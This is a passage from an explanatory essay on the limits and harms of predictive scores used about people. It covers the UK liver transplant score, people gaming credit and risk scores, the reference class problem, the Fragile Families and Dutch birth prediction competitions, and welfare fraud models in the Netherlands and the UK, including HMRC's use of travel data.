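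2. If it reaches the ordinary adult list, a random draw sends it to the patients ranked by TBS with a probability of 90%. Otherwise it goes to patients with "variant syndromes", whom the scheme ranks by waiting time.
3. For the TBS group, software calculates a score for each patient of suitable blood group and weight, using 16 characteristics of the patient and 6 of the donor.
4. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and if the centre declines it, the next patient does.

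The five-year limit matters most for young patients. In a hypothetical example, a patient of 30 would live 3 years without a transplant and 40 with one. A patient of 65 would live 1 year without a transplant and 15 with one. The transplant would give the younger patient 37 more years and the older patient 14. If only the first five years count, the gains are 2 years for the younger patient and 4 for the older, so the older patient gets the liver.

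The formula's predictions for patients assessed at Scotland's liver transplant unit, combined with some synthetic data, show the same pattern. The two age groups had equally severe liver disease by the standard measure.

| Age | Median predicted survival without a transplant | Median predicted survival with one | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 49 | 861 days | 1,573 days | 706 |
| 60 or over | 263 days | 1,599 days | 1,317 |

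Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that, under the five-year limit, most groups of patients have almost the same expected survival after a transplant, about 4.5 years. The score therefore mostly measures how soon someone will die without a transplant, although its developers justified it as also accounting for survival afterwards.

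The developers chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. Even five-year survival was hard to estimate for M1. According to the methods paper, few patients are still waiting after two years, so the statisticians estimated later survival partly from other registries. They also had to deal with decision dependency, because doctors had tended to transplant patients at high risk of death, which removed them from the waiting-list data just before they might have died.

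A patient group warned about the limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. Narayanan and colleagues quote its objection that the formula would underestimate the life-years that younger patients gain. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that patients aged 26 to 39 already waited an average of 172 days under the old system, about 40 days longer than those over 60. The gap grew to 156 days under the new scheme.

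Patients with liver cancer had a different problem. The developers had fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer, and the formula predicted that, other things being equal, a patient would survive longer on the list with cancer than without it. Narayanan and colleagues report that for the first three years the score rarely allocated livers to cancer patients. This looks more like a modelling error than an incomplete objective. In a comment on their essay, a reader cites a reply in which Raj and others argue that the result is less absurd than it sounds, because young cancer patients tend to have more stable livers and can do badly after an early transplant if the cancer returns.

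### What the transplant authority answered and changed

NHS Blood and Transplant's chief nurse, Olive McGowan, told BBC News that the priority must be to prevent deaths on the waiting list and to transplant those most in need. That is a serious defence of one aim, but when NHS Blood and Transplant launched the scheme, it expected both to reduce those deaths and to increase the life-years gained from transplants. A five-year score can help reduce deaths on the waiting list while neglecting life-years gained.

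The evidence that the new scheme prevented deaths is less clear than either side suggests. Narayanan and colleagues accept follow-up studies that found it saves more lives than the old one, though they suspect that sharing livers nationally explains part of this. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that under the scheme between 6% and 12% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined, compared with 10% to 11% before it. The pandemic disrupted some of the later years, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the formula. Survival in the first year after a transplant did not change significantly.

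The authority updated the score's estimates in October 2022, partly because of concern about cancer patients, but kept the five-year limit. In April 2025 seven patient organisations asked for the score to give more weight to life-years beyond five years and to count quality of life, and for the calculation to be peer reviewed. Their joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), includes accounts from people who had been too ill to work for years while they waited. PSC is a bile duct disease that doctors typically diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties.

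The draft from a formal review of the scheme, as described in PSC Support's *NLOS*, recommended a score based on need that includes quality of life, no unadjusted use of age, a public calculator and an appeals process. PSC Support also complained that changes agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for over five years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* reports that the review is complete and will move to implementation, but the policy in force from October 2025 still ranks patients by TBS and uses age as an input.

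Basing the score openly on need would make the five-year limit matter less, because most of the relevant deaths happen soon. It would also mean no longer trying to maximise life-years. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told BBC News that any adjustment in favour of one group will disadvantage another. This is true while livers are scarce, but it doesn't justify a disadvantage caused by a shortage of data rather than by a decision about who should have priority.

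Strict ranking makes an omission like this more damaging. A doctor who uses a score as one consideration can allow for what it leaves out. Centres still have this freedom with livers from donors who died when their circulation stopped, and PSC Support calls it a lifeline for some patients whom the national ranking disadvantages.

### When people change what is measured

Liver patients can do little to alter their blood results, but many proxies are easier to influence. Wang and colleagues mention that the COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that some people must be "treated roughly" to send them a message. A defendant who knows how the answer will be used can disagree. Borrowers open store cards they don't need because a longer credit record raises their scores.

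Gaming raises a score without a matching improvement in the construct it is meant to measure, while real improvement raises both. Paying off a debt and opening an unnecessary credit card can both raise a borrower's credit score, but only paying off the debt makes the borrower more likely to repay the next loan. Buying books for a child might be gaming or improvement, depending on whether the child reads them. A score can therefore reward both kinds of behaviour through the same attribute, and a bank that sees only the final score can't tell them apart.

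A score can also create a harmful incentive while remaining accurate. Life Years from Transplant (LYFT), a score proposed in the United States for allocating kidneys, would have given priority to patients with longer predicted survival after a transplant. Wang and colleagues explain that this would have weakened patients' reasons to look after their kidneys, since someone whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant. The proposal failed partly because of this objection. If a patient had responded this way, the prediction would still have been accurate, because younger recipients do tend to live longer, but the patient's own health would have suffered. The objection concerned what patients might do, not observed behaviour, and many would surely have protected their kidneys anyway.

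In *Strategic Classification*, published in 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues modelled gaming as a contest with two moves. The institution announces a rule f. A person with attributes x then presents the attributes x′ that maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the value of the decision the person would get, and c is the cost of changing x into x′. The institution wants a rule that classifies people correctly after they have responded to it. Hardt and colleagues proved that the institution can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a certain simple structure, but that for general costs, finding even a good approximation can be computationally intractable. They assume that people's true status never changes, so every response counts as gaming in their model.

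A lender can counter gaming by raising its threshold, but some good borrowers then have to pay to qualify. Suppose borrowers with an honest credit score of 600 or more are good risks, a loan is worth £200 to each applicant, and raising a score artificially costs £5 a point. If the bank lends to anyone with a score of 600 or more, applicants with honest scores from 560 to 599 will buy enough points to qualify. If it raises the threshold to 640, only those with honest scores of 600 or more will find it worthwhile to qualify. The bank then lends only to good risks, but a borrower with an honest score of 600 has to spend £200, the full value of the loan to them, on raising their score.

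Now suppose a point costs poorer applicants £10, perhaps because they have less time or can't get advice. They can afford only 20 points, so a bank with a threshold of 640 turns away those with honest scores between 600 and 619, even though they are good risks. Lowering the threshold to 620 would let them in, but it would also let in richer applicants with honest scores as low as 580, so no single threshold is right for both groups.

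Real improvement also costs money. Paying off a debt does, and moving to a safer neighbourhood costs much more. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that grants driving licences by predicted accident risk. Families move to wealthier areas to help their teenagers qualify, which raises house prices there. Teenagers whose families can't afford to move are less likely to qualify, even though they are no worse at driving.

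### Models that expect gaming

Developers can reply that gaming is a reason to design better models, not to abandon prediction. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight tested this in a field experiment in Kenya, where lenders already use phone data to decide who gets a loan. An app recorded how participants used their phones, and the researchers paid them to change particular habits, which showed how hard each habit was to change. They then built models that took this difficulty into account, and offered participants rewards if a model classified them in a given way. When participants knew how the models worked, the models that allowed for gaming outperformed ordinary ones.

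Suppose people can change one attribute that affects their score, such as the number of calls they make. Each call adds β points, each point is worth one unit of money, and making d extra calls costs cd²/2. A person gains most by making β/c extra calls, which adds β²/c points. If c is the same for everyone, all scores rise equally and the ranking stays the same. Gaming destroys information only when c differs between people, so that some find it easier than others to raise their scores.

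With β = 2, a person with c = 1 gains 4 points and a person with c = 0.25 gains 16, a difference of 12 that is unrelated to creditworthiness. Halving the weight to β = 1 reduces the gains to 1 and 4, a difference of 3. This cuts the distortion by three-quarters, but the genuine information in the attribute also counts for half as much. A model designed to account for gaming therefore puts less weight on habits that are easy to change, especially where the difficulty varies a lot between people.

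This protection makes the model less accurate because it discounts useful information, and it does so needlessly if few people game the score. The developers also need to know how difficult manipulation is, which took a special experiment to measure in Kenya, and that difficulty can change once someone sells a service that automates it. The experiment's rewards were small payments from researchers, so it doesn't show how hard people would try when a mortgage or their liberty was at stake.

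Keeping the formula secret is an easier defence, but it prevents people from finding mistakes. Health officials repeatedly told Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old waiting for a liver, that she wouldn't understand how her age affected her score. She later learned this from a web calculator that outside researchers had built. Secrecy offers little protection in a case like hers because patients can hardly fake the inputs. It may offer more in lending, but it also gives an advantage to applicants who can pay someone to work out the rule. The main advantage of the Kenyan method is that an institution can publish its formula and still expect it to work.

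Attributes that people cannot change, such as age or past convictions, are the hardest to game. But a model that relies on them also gives people no way to improve their scores by becoming less likely to default or reoffend. A borrower who has learned to manage money, or a defendant who has stopped drinking, will get much the same score as before.

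## How much a score can say about one person

A 30% risk of re-arrest means that about 30 in 100 past defendants with similar records were re-arrested. It doesn't show whether the defendant now in court is more or less likely to be re-arrested than others with similar records. For example, if the court's records don't mention drinking, a defendant who has stopped drinking gets the same score as one with an otherwise similar record who hasn't.

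### What a 30% risk refers to

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives the example of COVR, software that informs expert testimony on whether to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital. A typical report puts the chance that a named person will be violent in the next several months at 26%, with a range of 20% to 32%. Nobody can check the 26% as they could a measurement of the person, because those months will happen only once and the person will either be violent or not. The range doesn't help much, because it usually reflects uncertainty about the average for the person's group. More data would narrow it even if the people in the group differed from each other as much as before.

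Suppose 100 people have a score of 30%, and 30 of them are re-arrested. Each may have had a 30% chance, or 30 may have been certain to be re-arrested and 70 certain not to be, with the records leaving out whatever separated them. The data would look the same in both cases, so a calibrated score of 30% doesn't show that the outcome was down to chance. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) use a similar example about rain to make this point in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*.

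The score also depends on which group the analyst compares the person with. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose the fictional school district has records of 400 past pupils of four kinds, 100 of each.

| Attendance | Test marks | Left without a diploma | Score from attendance alone | Score from test marks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | High | 10 of 100 | 20% | 20% |
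| Poor | High | 30 of 100 | 40% | 20% |
| Good | Low | 30 of 100 | 20% | 40% |
| Poor | Low | 50 of 100 | 40% | 40% |

Ana, a new pupil, has poor attendance and high test marks. Her risk is 40% if the district uses only attendance, 20% if it uses only test marks and 30% if it uses both. Each figure is the true rate for a group she belongs to.

If the district looked for past pupils who matched Ana on everything it knows about her, it would find hardly any, because even 30 yes-or-no attributes allow more than a billion combinations. A model therefore has to learn from pupils who differ from her in some ways, and its developers' choices affect which ones. New information can also change a score when nothing about the person has changed. Dawid cites a study of released offenders who did a simple task in a brain scanner. Those with low activity in one region had a 52% chance of re-arrest within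 four years, compared with 31% for those with high activity. A court that ordered the scan would estimate a different risk for the same defendant.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this isn't really a problem, because an institution can choose a method that is calibrated for the groups it cares about. That is good advice for a bank that wants its predictions to be right for each region, but it doesn't settle Ana's case. The attendance model is calibrated for pupils with poor attendance and the test model for pupils with high marks, so someone still has to decide which groups matter. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) adds that, unless predictions are perfect, everyone belongs both to groups for which the scores are calibrated and to groups for which they aren't. For example, the attendance model overstates the risk of pupils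 who, like Ana, attend poorly but have high marks.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

The district's two simple models are equally accurate, each with an average squared error of 0.20, but they give different scores to half of the pupils. If the district offers tutoring to anyone with a score above 35%, Ana gets a tutor under one model but not the other, and there is no reason based on accuracy to prefer either model.

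Real models usually have more attributes in common, so they may disagree less. The hospital models that Watson-Daniels and colleagues compared, for example, could differ on only about 1% to 2% of decisions. The disagreement can be much larger when models use different attributes. Ralph Stern, a doctor, notes in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) that valid medical methods can give the same patient very different risks. Wang and colleagues cite similar evidence from the courts. Models that predicted missed court dates gave such uncertain estimates for individuals that they could put defendants with the same true risk into very different risk groups.

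Roth and colleagues show that two parties who share the same data can largely resolve such a disagreement between their models. The parties find a large group of people for whom one model consistently gives higher predictions than the other, and measure how often the outcome occurred in that group. At least one model must be wrong about the group's average, so they correct that model and repeat. Each correction reduces the squared error, and the models soon agree about almost everyone.

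In the district, one model gives pupils with poor attendance and high marks a 40% chance of leaving, and the other gives them 20%. The records show that 30% leave, so both models move to 30%. The same happens for pupils with good attendance and low marks. The models now agree on every pupil, and their error has fallen from 0.20 to 0.195. But both still give 40% to pupils with poor attendance and low marks, half of whom leave, because the models never disagreed about them. Roth and colleagues say clearly that their method guarantees that the models will agree, but not that their predictions will be correct.

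They also consider someone they call Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. Because there are few such people, an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or use the more favourable score. This deals well with arbitrary differences between models, provided the institution looks for them. Many institutions buy a single model and never learn who would have scored differently under another.

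### Why most flags can be wrong

An institution learns even less about a person from a flag when the outcome is rare. Suppose 10,000 people take a test for an outcome that 1% of them will have. The test flags 80% of the people who will have the outcome and 10% of those who won't.

| | Will have the outcome | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
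| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged people, or 7.5%, will have the outcome. The test is still useful, because the people it flags have seven and a half times the average risk, while those it doesn't flag have a risk of only 0.2%. Most flags are wrong because people without the outcome are so much more common that the small share wrongly flagged outnumbers everyone correctly flagged. For most flags to be right, the test would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 0.8% of the people without the outcome.

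The share of correct flags changes with how common the outcome is. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people (10%) were going to have it, the same test would correctly flag 800 of them and wrongly flag 900 others, so 47% of its flags would be right.

### How well anyone can predict a life

Better models would make fewer of these mistakes, so it matters how accurate predictions about people's lives can become. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. By the time the children were nine, researchers had collected 12,942 variables on 4,242 families through repeated interviews, tests of the children and home visits.

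In a 2017 competition, research teams tried to predict six outcomes for families when the child was 15, including the child's school grades, eviction and a parent being laid off. The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half of the families and kept back the rest for testing. None of the 160 teams predicted any outcome well. The best R² (the share of variation explained) was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be if the teams had predicted the average for everyone.

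The best models were only slightly more accurate than a regression with four variables chosen by an expert. Although the teams used different methods, their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. Accuracy depended much more on the family than on the team making the prediction.

Because six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, they report a median R² of 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (R² of 0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53), but these change slowly or follow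 an obvious path. A model using only a child's sex and relative height at nine predicted height at 15 about as well as the full procedure. Across all outcomes, the full procedure's median gain in R² over a single-variable model was 0.01.

These results are for predictions made six years ahead, while many public agencies predict only weeks or months ahead, which is probably easier. Cantrell and colleagues also had data on only 2,121 families and did not try the newest methods.

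*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Dutch competition that tested whether far more data and newer models would help. The 147 researchers who took part tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used government registers of income, work, housing and family ties, which covered the whole population of that age, about 6 million people. Others used a survey that asked about health, relationships and plans for children, but outcomes were known for only 1,382 people. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of future parents a model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are right. A perfect score is 1.

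| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| Share of them that the best model found | 64% | 66% |
| Share of its positive predictions that were right | 55% | 91% |
| F1 of the best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| F1 of a model with a few demographic variables | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| F1 of a model using only stated plans for children | not available | 0.64 |

The survey model's lead is smaller than it looks, because F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model scored 0.63. Still, millions of extra records did not make up for the missing question about whether people wanted a child. Adding more people to the register model's training data made little difference beyond about 100,000.

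A language model and a transformer trained on sequences of life events both scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly below an ordinary method that combines many decision trees. The competition ended in October 2024, so its results are little evidence of how the much stronger language models of 2026 would perform.

A newer result is more favourable to language models. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) turned the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey into text and trained a language model on them. Given someone's history up to some point, the model correctly predicted both the next recorded event and the person's age at the time in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best rival method. This is an advance mostly in predicting timing, since the figures for the type of event alone were 61.6% and 58.2%. Some next events are also easy to guess, such as the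 end of military service after its start. An agency usually needs to predict something harder, such as which of many similar people will lose their homes.

### Missing data and chance

Two people with the same record can have different outcomes because the record leaves something out or because of events nobody could have foreseen. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) looked for both causes by interviewing 40 families from the Fragile Families study. They chose many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted.

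Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended school online, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. This happened years after the last data used for the predictions were collected, so even a better survey at age nine could not have recorded it. Lola did better than predicted (3.75 against 3.04), probably with the help of a neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt. The survey had no questions about them, though it could have included some. Hennessey did much worse than predicted (1.25 against 2.71). At nine she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest available answer. She later described physical fights at home and said her mother sometimes threw her out.

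Lundberg and colleagues connect these cases to a standard formula, which divides a model's expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

Here f(X) is the model's prediction. The first part comes from differences among people with identical records, and only new attributes can reduce it. The second comes from errors in estimating the average outcome for each kind of record. Records on more people reduce only this second part. Adding attributes can increase it, because the model then has more to learn from the same number of people. Collecting more data can therefore make predictions better or worse, depending on what an institution collects.

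Statisticians often call the first part "irreducible", but it includes Lola's grandparents as well as Charles's basement. Yan and Rahal (2024) object to the word in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*. They argue that how hard an outcome is to predict always depends on the information used, and that nobody can know how much of the remaining error better measurement would remove. They are right that low accuracy today doesn't prove that lives are unpredictable. But a court or a school has to decide with the records it has, and its errors are just as large whether they come from chance or from information that nobody collected.

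Births are unusual because biology lets researchers estimate how much depends on chance. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which births depended only on age, having a partner, wanting a child, and luck in conception, miscarriage and failed contraception. A model given each person's age, partnership status and wish for a child reached an F1 of 0.88 to 0.96 for a population like the one in the registers, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The real register model fell 0.41 short of a perfect score, and these kinds of luck account for only 0.04 to 0.12 of that gap. The rest comes from a mixture of missing information, imperfect methods and other luck, such as meeting a partner or losing a job. Missing information certainly accounts for some of it, because the survey model did much worse without the questions about people's plans.

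Nobody has a comparable estimate for crime or dropping out of school. Wang and colleagues note that some crimes are committed on the spur of the moment, which suggests that chance affects crime too, but doesn't show how much.

### Moving a model to a new place

All of these tests trained and tested models on people from the same population. A model that an institution buys was usually trained on people from somewhere else. The Ohio Risk Assessment System, for example, is used across the United States, although its developers built and validated it on a small sample of defendants in Ohio.

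A score can be far too high when a test moves to a place where the outcome is much rarer, as violent reoffending is in some places that use the Public Safety Assessment. In the 10,000-person example, 10% of people have the outcome, and 47% of those flagged have it. If a court uses the same test where only 1% of people have the outcome, 7.5% of flagged defendants will have it, but the software will still report 47%. The court can't detect this error from the AUC, because the test still catches 80% of people who have the outcome and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. It would have to compare the scores with local outcomes. At a rate of 1%, even 1,000 cases would include only about ten people who reoffended, so a small county could need years to do this properly.

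The Epic sepsis tool had a different fault. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had claimed at least 0.76. A difference in how common sepsis was wouldn't by itself explain the gap, but the patients, record-keeping or definition of sepsis may have differed from those in Epic's own tests. The tool flagged 18% of patients and caught 33% of sepsis cases, while flagging as many patients at random would have caught 18%. If 7% of patients had sepsis, only about one alert in eight was right. Nurses and doctors who get so many false alarms may start ignoring the alerts.

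Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version after the study and a series of news reports, according to Wang and colleagues. Other sepsis systems have done better. Liu and colleagues cite one that led to more treatment, evidence that another can keep working at a second site, and a third whose introduction was followed by fewer deaths. The last result comes from a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. These findings show that the failure was not inevitable, but not that Epic's later versions work.

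A model can become less accurate over time, just as it can when used in a different place. The lending company Upstart acknowledges that its models may not predict repayment accurately in a bad economy. A hospital or bank therefore needs to test a model on its own recent cases before relying on it, and to keep testing it afterwards.

### When a weak score is still worth using

A weak predictor can still improve a decision if the alternative is weaker. In the 10,000-person example, the test flags 1,070 people, including 80 of the 100 who will have the outcome. Picking 1,070 people at random would find about 11 of those 100. Yet the test's R² is 0.05, no better than that of the best models of eviction or layoffs in the Fragile Families Challenge. Those models may not be as useful as the test, since the same R² can come from different patterns of error. But a low R² alone doesn't show that a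 score is useless for choosing whom to help, especially when the outcome is rare.

A score should be compared with what the institution would otherwise use, which might be a caseworker's judgement or a simple rule but is seldom a lottery. Simple rules are often hard to beat. In the Dutch competition, only 38% of the survey models did better than the model that used only people's stated plans. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a model with two attributes nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether a complex model is more accurate than a simple one or an expert, and whether any gain is worth the extra cost.

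The value of a weak score also depends on what happens to the people it wrongly flags. The test wrongly flags about 12 people for every one it flags correctly, so acting on it does good overall only if the benefit of each correct flag is more than 12 times the harm of each false one. A phone call offering help with the rent could easily meet that standard, but it is much harder to justify jailing 990 people who would have done nothing wrong in order to stop 80 who would.

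## What is known about harm to the people decided about

Few institutions track what happens to people their systems wrongly flag. Even when flagged people have clearly been harmed, the prediction may not have caused the harm.

### When a harm is the prediction's fault

To show that an invalid prediction caused a harm, an investigator needs to know which people the system flagged, what label it was trained to predict, what officials did to those people, and what would have happened to them otherwise, which is the hardest to find out.

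Suppose a city pays benefits to 10,000 households, and 1,000 of their claims contain an error. A model flags 500 claims, 150 of which contain errors, and investigators visit all 500 households, 350 of them needlessly. If the city would otherwise have visited 500 households at random, about 450 visits would have been needless, so using the model prevents about 100 needless visits. Using it may still be unfair if, say, most of the 350 households are headed by single mothers, since random visits would have been spread evenly across all households.

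Now suppose that two-thirds of the errors are honest mistakes worth €200 each, and that the city makes anyone with an error repay a full year's benefit of €8,000. The model leads investigators to 100 honest households, each of which must repay €7,800 more than it received in error. Random visits would have found about 33 such households. The repayment rule determines the size of each debt, but the model affects who ends up in debt, so the rule does more damage when the model predicts errors better.

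Decisions meant to change people's behaviour are harder to judge. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) sort defendants into four types: those who would not be re-arrested with or without cash bail, those who would be re-arrested either way, those for whom bail would prevent a re-arrest, and those for whom it would cause one. Bail imposed on anyone outside the third type burdens the defendant without preventing a re-arrest. Nobody can observe which type a particular defendant is.

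The harms also differ in kind, and in the evidence that would reveal them.

| Harm | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful investigation | A social worker visits a family whose children are safe | The findings of investigations |
| Lost help | A sick patient gets a low score and no extra care | The later health of patients the hospital did not select |
| Lost liberty | A defendant can't pay bail and stays in jail | Days in jail, compared with similar defendants whose judges saw no score |
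| Debt | A parent has to repay a year's benefit | Repayment demands and later corrections |
| Stigma | Officials record someone as a suspected fraudster | Records of who saw the entry, and interviews with the person |

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Critics of automated fraud detection cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal more than any other case. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority scored applications for childcare benefit with a self-learning model. It trained the model on past applications it considered correct or incorrect, so the label covered mistakes as well as fraud. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to a 2021 report by Amnesty International, the system gave them no reason for a high score, so they had little basis for overriding it. The model also used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as an input. In 2020 the Dutch data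 protection authority concluded that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

Much of the financial ruin came instead from an all-or-nothing repayment rule. A parent who failed to pay or document even a small part of their own share of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, and some debts ran to tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this rule until October 2019. Officials could also refuse a payment plan to parents they accused of intent or gross negligence.

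Many of the worst-hit parents came under suspicion without being scored individually. Investigators suspected the agency that arranged their childcare and stopped its clients' benefits as a group. The tax authority also kept a separate blacklist of about 270,000 possible fraudsters, many of whom never knew they were listed. This list, which was not a predictive model, is the clearest example of stigma in the affair.

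The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021 and has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims. That total includes people the model never selected, so it does not measure the harm the model caused, although it is often used that way. Working out the model's share would require tracing which victims were selected because of their scores and estimating how many of them the tax authority would have investigated anyway. The model's use of nationality as an input is strong evidence that it directed suspicion unfairly. The size of the parents' debts is evidence about the rules for recovering benefits.

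### Rotterdam, Amsterdam and the British welfare department

Rotterdam used a model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients for investigation. The city suspended it after its own audit office warned of biased results. The model had been trained on 12,707 earlier investigations, using 315 attributes of each person. The label was whether investigators had found a breach of the rules, so it existed only for people the city had already chosen to investigate. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and published an analysis in 2023, which found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch tended to raise a person's score.

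People near the top of the ranking could face an intrusive investigation and lose their benefits if it went badly. The journalists' reconstruction is good evidence of who was likely to be ranked high, but scores alone can't show how many people lost money because of the model, or how many of them an investigator would have called in without it.

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes with Smart Check, a model that scored new welfare applications using only 15 attributes, excluding gender and nationality. The developers trained it on the results of earlier investigations. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported in 2025 that, in tests on past records, the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. They also reported that the gap almost disappeared after the developers gave some training cases more weight.

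In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications for three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it. Flagged applications were investigated, so some people went through needless checks, but the city ended the pilot before many did. The model had passed a bias test on past records, but those records covered only people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered everyone who applied. Passing that test was therefore weak evidence that the model would be unbiased in the pilot. Chance may also have contributed to the reversal, because the pilot was so short.

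Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has published much less. Coston cites press investigations that found a fraud model the department had used made more errors for some groups than others, including by age and disability. In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many claims such models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share of the referrals had been upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The department replied that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

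The word "directly" in the reply leaves open the possibility that a model brings a claim to the attention of an official, who then refers it. The department also mentioned reviews of claims "at risk of being incorrect", but didn't explain how it identifies them. It gave none of the figures requested, so outsiders can't tell from this reply how many people, if any, a model has affected.

### A bad proxy without machine learning

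Britain's tax authority, HMRC, did comparable damage with a simple rule. It pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, and claimants generally have to live in the UK. To find people who had moved abroad, HMRC had the Home Office match its claimants to airline data and report anyone who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. HMRC was using a departure with no matching return as a proxy for living abroad.

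The proxy had obvious gaps. The data came from passenger details that airlines submit before a flight, so they included people who had cancelled. The data also covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned. So did someone who flew from Belfast, came back through Dublin and crossed the land border.

HMRC knew that travel data couldn't establish where anyone lived. In a pilot in 2024, experienced staff first checked payroll records and ruled out claimants who still had a job in the UK. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how this changed when the scheme expanded in August 2025. The experienced staff were not available, and HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process because it considered the check too complicated for temporary staff. The matching also began to cover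 absences over the previous five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only later. HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, then sent claimants a form. For travel to most European countries, the form had 73 questions, up from 14 in the pilot.

Some newspapers overstated the result. The Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* reported that 23,000 families had their benefits "wrongly stripped". In the audit, 23,794 is the total number of claimants whose payments HMRC suspended, including those it suspended correctly.

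| Position in April 2026 | Claimants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 8,829 | 37% |
| Cleared by a payroll check after suspension | 5,327 | 22% |
| Found ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Still open | 628 | 3% |

About 14,000 families lost payments they were entitled to, at least for a time. The National Audit Office's press release for the audit, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, gives a lower figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants, which leaves out those cleared by the payroll check. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament that by late July the count was about 14,400 eligible and 9,300 ineligible.

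Even these counts use imperfect labels. HMRC ended the benefit of anyone who didn't reply to its letter, so some people counted as ineligible may have been UK residents. The number found ineligible fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July as claimants challenged decisions. HMRC also began letting people confirm by phone, without documents, that they lived in the UK, so some people counted as eligible may have given false answers.

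A person made every decision to suspend a payment, but this did little to protect claimants because HMRC had removed the check that would have given its staff a reason to doubt the travel data. Running that check first could have spared up to 5,327 families, more than a third of those whose payments were wrongly suspended. The proxy was least accurate in Northern Ireland, where Marks reports that 744 of the 826 claimants whose payments were suspended (90%) were eligible.

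At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children gets £44.95 a week in Child Benefit. HMRC had resolved 93% of the eligible cases by the end of December, leaving roughly 1,000 families still waiting. It backdated the payments but couldn't tell the auditors how long families had waited on average. By April it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. HMRC has pointed to this low total in its defence. But claimants had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated, so the total is a poor measure of how many suffered.

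HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with the payroll check restored, data on ferries and trains added, and a month for claimants to reply before it stops any payment. In almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July, the claimant was ineligible, so about half of the flags were still wrong. But a wrongly flagged family now usually has to do some paperwork instead of losing its income. HMRC reduced the harm by changing how it treated flagged people, even though its proxy remained poor.

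### A trial in child protection

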